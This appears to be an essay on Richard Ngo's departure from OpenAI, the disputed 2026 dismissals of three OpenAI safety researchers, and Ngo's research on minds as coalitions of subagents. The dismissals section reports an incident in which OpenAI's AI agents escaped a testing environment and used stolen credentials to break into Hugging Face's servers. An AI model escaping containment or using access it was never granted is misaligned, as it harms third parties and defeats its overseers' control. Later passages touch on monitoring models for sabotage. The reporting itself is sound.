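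Safety staff can also make a company look more responsible than it is. Other commenters on LessWrong made this point about the Superalignment team, since OpenAI's promise to give the team a share of its computing power was good publicity whether or not the company kept it. Staying at a company can also change what employees believe. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the majority's opinion and employees' incentives shape what seems reasonable inside a company. He wasn't surprised that AI companies tend to conclude it would be good for humanity if they won the race.

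How much someone gains by staying depends a lot on their work. Brundage thought policy research was better done outside more often than safety and security work was, which seems right. An engineer who monitors unreleased models can't do that job from outside. Ngo could forecast and write about governance almost anywhere. The main thing he gave up was regular contact with Altman, which was much less valuable if he couldn't trust what Altman told him. Shlegeris's argument is therefore a good reason for some people to stay, but only a weak one for Ngo.

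It might not have kept many of the others either. One commenter replied to Shlegeris that perhaps one or two of the safety staff who quit leading labs did so to protest poor safety policies, and that none of those few had seen staying as a realistic option.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, two of the three safety staff OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, had the kind of job that Shlegeris's argument is about. They worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident it had revealed in July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

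News of the dismissals came out on 1 October, and the three researchers published a four-page letter a week later. OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It insisted that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, in ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it didn't say publicly what the violations were.

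The three gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he answered that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that the IT department never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Their letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also denied leaking concerns to the news site The Information about how well OpenAI could monitor its new Astra model. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access, and that colleagues had become afraid to speak up.

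Neither side has proved its case. Korbak could have had good reason to talk to METR and still have broken a rule about what he could share. Employers often keep the details of dismissals private, so OpenAI's silence doesn't show that it had no good reason. But a company that publicly accuses people of misconduct without giving details is asking everyone to take its word. Wang's account is at least specific enough for OpenAI to check, because a request to the IT department should leave a record.

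These three were dismissed, so they shouldn't be counted among the people who resigned over safety. We can learn something about what people think of a company from their decision to resign, but a dismissal reflects the company's opinion of them, or what it wants others to believe. Both sides also have more reason to slant their accounts after a dismissal, since the people dismissed have reputations to defend and the company may have to justify itself to its remaining staff and perhaps a court. Ngo, by contrast, chose when to leave and how to explain it, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have disputed his account.

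## What has Ngo done and argued since leaving?

When he resigned, Ngo planned to spend a few months doing mostly independent research on AI governance and theoretical alignment. In the Manifold interview, published almost seventeen months later, he told Hsu he was still working independently and would like to carry on "ideally indefinitely".

He now works mainly on agent foundations, theoretical research on what goals, agents and rational choice are, which he hopes will give alignment a firmer basis. He used to doubt that this research was useful, and included a week of it in his AGI Safety Fundamentals course only as a compromise. He had associated it with studying what a computer with unlimited power would do, which reveals little about real machines. He became more hopeful once he saw it as a way to study how several agents interact. This connected it to his other subject, AI governance,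 which also means getting many parties with different goals to live with the same rules.

### Why he wants to stay independent

Ngo thinks institutions push researchers to conform even when they are formally free. His example was tenured professors, who can in theory work on anything but usually stick to the same topics as before. He suggested to Hsu that concern for their PhD students might be the reason, since a professor with odd interests will struggle to find them jobs. Hsu, a professor himself, thought it mattered more that universities mostly give tenure to people who are already a bit conformist, and that those people still want keynote invitations and a 5% raise instead of a 3% one.

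Ngo also thinks academic publishing, which requires clean formal definitions, pushes safety researchers to adopt a tidy definition even when it's wrong. The hard part is getting from a vague idea to the right definition, which can take years with little to show for it. He admits that many researchers know more than he does about machine learning theory or economics, but he hopes his advantage is that he can "think the unpublishable thoughts for long enough" to reach publishable ones.

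Working without colleagues and reviewers is a gamble, because they also catch mistakes, and a researcher without them can spend a decade on an idea that never becomes precise. Hsu recalled that the best computer science departments once refused to hire anyone who worked on neural networks, which was a terrible error in hindsight. But the same snobbery also stopped bad ideas, and nobody keeps a count of those.

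Working alone doesn't remove every incentive either. Ngo wrote in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that he couldn't "in good conscience recommend" working at an organisation called Resolution. He added that he often discussed in the abstract how incentives and power skew people's thinking, but had failed to allow for it in this case.

Ngo's profile on the Effective Altruism Forum lists Thinking Complete as his blog. In a comment there, he said he was using his blog to share what he had learned from episodes such as the OpenAI board crisis and from talking to the company's co-founders. He also has a Substack newsletter, *Mind the Future*, for which Reletter counts 11 issues, all free. He has posted his main research idea on LessWrong, where other researchers argue with him in the comments.

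### A mind as a coalition

The idea is that an intelligent agent is a coalition of smaller agents with partly different goals. Ngo gives the example of putting off going to bed, when one part of him wants to sleep and another wants something else, but they have to share a body. Each part may contain smaller parts, and people in turn make up companies and countries. Ngo wants a "scale-free" theory, one that holds at all these levels. He calls his approach "coalitional agency" and hopes to turn it into mathematics. He acknowledges that Marvin Minsky proposed something similar in *The Society of Mind* in 1986.

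The usual mathematical account of a rational agent is expected utility maximisation. The agent gives every outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. The probabilities represent its beliefs, and the utilities represent its goals. Ngo objects that real minds build beliefs and goals from the same concepts. Someone who wants to protect nature will want different things after learning what an ecosystem is, so the new belief also changes the goal.

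He also thinks the standard theory goes wrong when agents combine. Under assumptions that look reasonable, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that a group of such agents can merge into one only by maximising a weighted average of their utilities. Ngo applies this to Alice and Bob, who each care only about how many cakes they get and value every extra cake as much as the last.

Suppose there are ten cakes. Alice gets *a* of them, Bob gets the rest, and the merged agent gives Alice's utility a weight of *w*. It then maximises

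*w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × (10 − *a*).

If *w* is more than a half, every cake moved from Bob to Alice raises the total, so Alice gets all ten. If *w* is less than a half, Bob gets them all. At exactly a half, the total is always five, so the merged agent doesn't care who gets the cakes and the smallest bribe could sway it. No weight makes it prefer an even split. Alice and Bob could toss a coin for all ten cakes, but the loser would have a strong reason to back out.

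Ngo thinks they would do better to agree on a procedure, such as letting one of them cut and the other choose. The cutter has no reason to cheat, because an uneven cut leaves the cutter with the smaller share. Economists call a procedure incentive-compatible when everyone does best by following it honestly. Unlike an agreement about particular cakes, a procedure can also settle disputes that nobody foresaw.

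He suggests that something similar could happen inside a mind. Subagents could decide what to believe through a prediction market, betting on what will happen and gaining influence when they are right. They could bid at auction for the right to carry out a plan and collect its rewards, so that overselling a bad plan would leave them worse off. He proposes that they vote on values, because no later observation will reveal which value was correct.

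Ngo also approaches the same picture through active inference, a theory from neuroscience. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense, and a goal is a prediction held so firmly that it's easier to act to make it come true than to give it up. This explains how one system can hold both beliefs and goals, but Ngo thinks it leaves out how goals compete. He conjectures that adding markets, auctions and votes to active inference would give something much like the coalition that utility maximisers would form by bargaining. He describes the work as vague and tentative, and has invited collaborators with stronger mathematics.

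### What his critics found

The first objection, from a commenter, was to the cake example. If Alice values each cake as much as the last, she should be just as happy with an even chance of ten cakes as with five for certain. If cakes matter less to her the more she has, a weighted average can still split them. For instance, using the square root of each number of cakes, a merged agent with equal weights will choose five each. Ngo accepted the point and based his argument on trust instead. He said each side would exaggerate how hard it was to satisfy, and whoever learned that no more cake was coming would abandon the deal.

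Another commenter objected that merging agents should switch to any arrangement that would leave both better off, and that agents who always manage this end up maximising a weighted average after all. Ngo replied by comparing the merger to a marriage. The most consistent arrangement would make one spouse a dictator who takes the other's wishes into account, but the other would refuse, because nothing would hold the dictator to the bargain later. Couples and democracies accept some inefficiency so that everyone keeps a share of power.

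This is a good answer for people, but AI systems may have options that people lack. A critic suggested that an AI could build its own replacement together with another AI, which would watch the process, using code they had both agreed on. The first AI would then hand over everything it owned and shut down. Ngo replied that this works only if the goal is written in the code in a form the other side can read, which isn't the case for a neural network. His reply will be weaker if researchers, or the AI systems themselves, get much better at reading networks.

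A critic also questioned whether minds need subagents at all, citing a cut-down version of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a rational learner, which is flexible without having coalitions built into it. The example counts against the idea that all intelligence requires subagents, but it leaves open whether human minds, or the ones AI companies are training, work that way.

### How rivals turn into opposites

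Ngo told one of Hsu's co-interviewers that game theory, the standard mathematics of conflict and bargaining, can't capture what he is after because it leaves out "malleable utility functions", meaning goals that change, and the commitments by which subagents bind one another. That is too sweeping, since economists have models of changing preferences and of commitment. But the usual textbook game fixes what the players want before they start, so it can't explain how a conflict changes what they want.

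Two political parties may begin with fairly similar aims and a few real disagreements. As they compete, each comes to see the other's success as its own loss and starts to oppose whatever the other proposes. Eventually they are fighting over things neither used to care about. Ngo's example was the Republicans and the Democrats. He compared them with what psychologists call the "shadow", a set of goals that forms in a person out of resistance to the goals they openly hold.

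He sees a possible parallel in the "Waluigi effect", named after the wicked counterpart of the Nintendo character Luigi. The claim is that training a language model towards some set of values makes the opposite values easier to bring out. In Ngo's view, the model's personas are a bit like subagents competing to control its behaviour, and promoting one may help to define the persona that opposes it.

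Ngo himself called this "a loose analogy", and at present it's no more than that. A more ordinary explanation, which involves no rivalry, is that a model has to learn politeness well to be reliably polite, and in doing so it also learns how to be rude. Evidence for Ngo's version would be something inside the network that behaved like a faction, perhaps by resisting training and growing stronger under pressure. He hopes his theory will help researchers who study the insides of networks, because he thinks they don't yet know what they are looking for.

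If the theory worked, it would apply to people as well as machines. Ngo had warned his colleagues that the stakes of AGI amplify bias and tribalism, and he now wants a model of how that happens.

### A movement that can do harm

In his writing on politics, Ngo addresses the other difficulty in his resignation message, how to contribute in a way that is robustly positive. In the talk he posted on LessWrong in March 2025, he split the history of AI safety into three waves. From about 2005 to 2013, people mostly worked out ideas. Next they founded organisations, including OpenAI. In the third wave their actions affect national politics, and Ngo thinks this calls for different habits. A start-up that fails mostly hurts itself, so it makes sense for founders to chase a huge success, but someone who shapes the law on AI can do enormous harm by succeeding.

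In the talk, Ngo used environmentalism as a warning, saying it had caused climate change by blocking nuclear power. He later admitted that this was an overstatement and corrected a factual claim elsewhere in the talk. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a well-intentioned movement can block something that would have served its own aims.

Ngo recommended virtue, meaning a habit of doing the right things for the right reasons, because politics has few clear lines to show when you've gone too far. One reader replied that "be virtuous" isn't enough to tell anyone what to do. Ngo's other remedy was a better theory of politics. On the Effective Altruism Forum, he asked whether people would still feel clueless about founding AI safety movements if they had a theory of society and politics about as good as 20th-century economics. Such a theory would probably make them feel less clueless,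 but economists have often failed to foresee crises, and the arrival of AGI would have fewer precedents than an economic crisis.

He doesn't think people have to wait for the theory. In the same discussion he argued that it can be rational to follow an instinct without being able to predict where it leads. People have an instinct for honesty because honesty helps groups cooperate, so someone who can't foresee the effects of a policy can still refuse to lie for it. In his earlier essay *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, he warned of a spiral in which people try to control others, the attempt backfires, and their growing alarm makes them grab for more control.

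Ngo had begun to question the field's basic categories before he left OpenAI. In *Defining alignment research*, published that August, Ngo (2024) called the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research, which makes AI more able, "a fairly confused one". He argued that "alignment" and "capabilities" mainly describe AI systems and work badly as labels for research. In a later comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he asked whether anyone could draw a clear line between the two kinds of research and, if they were so similar, how people could think one extremely good and the other extremely bad. The question matters in a community that has honoured alignment researchers and debated shunning those who work on capabilities.

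The distinction between safety and capabilities research can still be useful even if it is blurred. A team that checks whether a model is sabotaging its work probably adds less to the model's abilities than a team that trains a larger model. A safety researcher who disagreed with Ngo listed several practical methods, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, that could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody could be sure beforehand that they would.

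### Norms or power?

*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a response on LessWrong, describes what Ngo considers the field's biggest mistake, its failure to recognise that science advances through new concepts, which eventually join up into a new way of seeing the subject. Ngo also accuses researchers of "jumping down the slippery slope", by which he means rushing into compromises with power and with mainstream machine learning. He wants to rebuild the intellectual habits he thinks the field has lost.

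*Pragmatisation the way forward*, another response, accepts Ngo's diagnosis of political naivety but rejects his remedy. It argues that better habits among researchers will achieve little unless other people are dealing with governments, insurers and investors. If a disaster suddenly made politicians willing to act, a movement that had focused on itself might have nothing ready for them to use. This is a serious problem for Ngo's approach, which is slow by design. His best defence is that he has never asked everyone to do theory. He told one of Hsu's co-interviewers that he wanted more people to work out in detail how a policy would operate, and fewer to rely on petitions.

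Another critic thought Ngo was too kind to the early days. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, had planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team and perhaps just one philosopher, which was hardly a humble plan. In the comments on *What just happened?*, Ngo replied that the plan at least "failed gracefully", because its first step was theoretical research. A group stuck at that step has built nothing dangerous. Considering what happens if a plan stalls halfway is probably his clearest practical test for whether a contribution is robustly positive.

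### Leaving effective altruism

Ngo joined the effective altruism movement more than a decade ago. He now counts himself on its forum among those who have "disengaged", and he doubts both the movement's focus on AI and its original spirit.

One of his reasons concerns Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in a fraud. Ngo finds it plausible that Bankman-Fried sincerely held most of effective altruism's stated principles. But he lacked the ordinary decency that the movement took for granted, so choosing allies by whether they share your goals wouldn't have screened him out.

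Ngo also distrusts calculations that AI safety does far more good per dollar than giving cash to poor people. He says a communist could use similar reasoning to show the same of a proletarian revolution. In both cases, the result depends mostly on the worldview behind the calculation. He doesn't extend this objection to global health, where cost-effectiveness has had a real role.

His politics have also moved away from those of many of his old allies. When a critic remarked that his framing matched right-wing talking points, Ngo answered that the simplest explanation was that he was right-wing, "in the MAGA sense not just the libertarian sense". His politics probably affect which failures he thinks of first, though they don't make his claims about failed movements wrong. He says he enjoys being contrarian, perhaps too much, and that people should discount his views somewhat because he prefers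 big ideas to careful detail.

### A pause, if someone can design one

When one of Hsu's co-interviewers asked about pausing AI development, Ngo said it "sounds good" if someone can find a good way to set it up, but he prefers less blunt measures. Whoever runs a pause would hold great power, and he wants people to spend more time working out how to keep such a body from becoming corrupt. He expects public alarm to keep growing whatever campaigners do, so he thinks its direction matters more than its size.

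He gives no probability of disaster to support this. He said that asking for one is like asking someone in 1500 to forecast the Industrial Revolution, when they couldn't have said what it was. He thinks anyone who understood the danger well enough to put a number on it would be about halfway to preventing it. Yudkowsky's central argument is that people should be very careful about building something smarter than themselves. Ngo finds this solid enough to devote a career to, but too abstract to support Yudkowsky's near-certainty. He thinks Yudkowsky spends too much effort weighing existing hypotheses, when perhaps nobody has thought of the right one yet.

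### The Gentle Romance

Ngo has also explored these questions in fiction. Manifold describes *The Gentle Romance*, published in December 2025, as a collection of 22 stories about the psychological and social effects of advanced AI. In many of them, Ngo imagines what would become of law, economics or personal relationships if people shared the world with much more capable minds. One of the stories is his attempt at physically plausible zombie fiction.

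The good future Ngo described in the interview has layers. Life on Earth stays fairly familiar, some communities hardly change at all, and the minds get stranger the further you travel into space. He is most interested in where the layers meet, and in how a far more intelligent society might go on treating a less intelligent one decently, though people's treatment of animals isn't an encouraging precedent.

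The book also explores what makes someone the same person over time, a question that runs through Ngo's research too. If a mind is a coalition, parts of it might one day live in different places. Ngo would like there to be several versions of himself, perhaps one on Earth and another in a data centre. But he would only step into a teleporter if it left the original intact.
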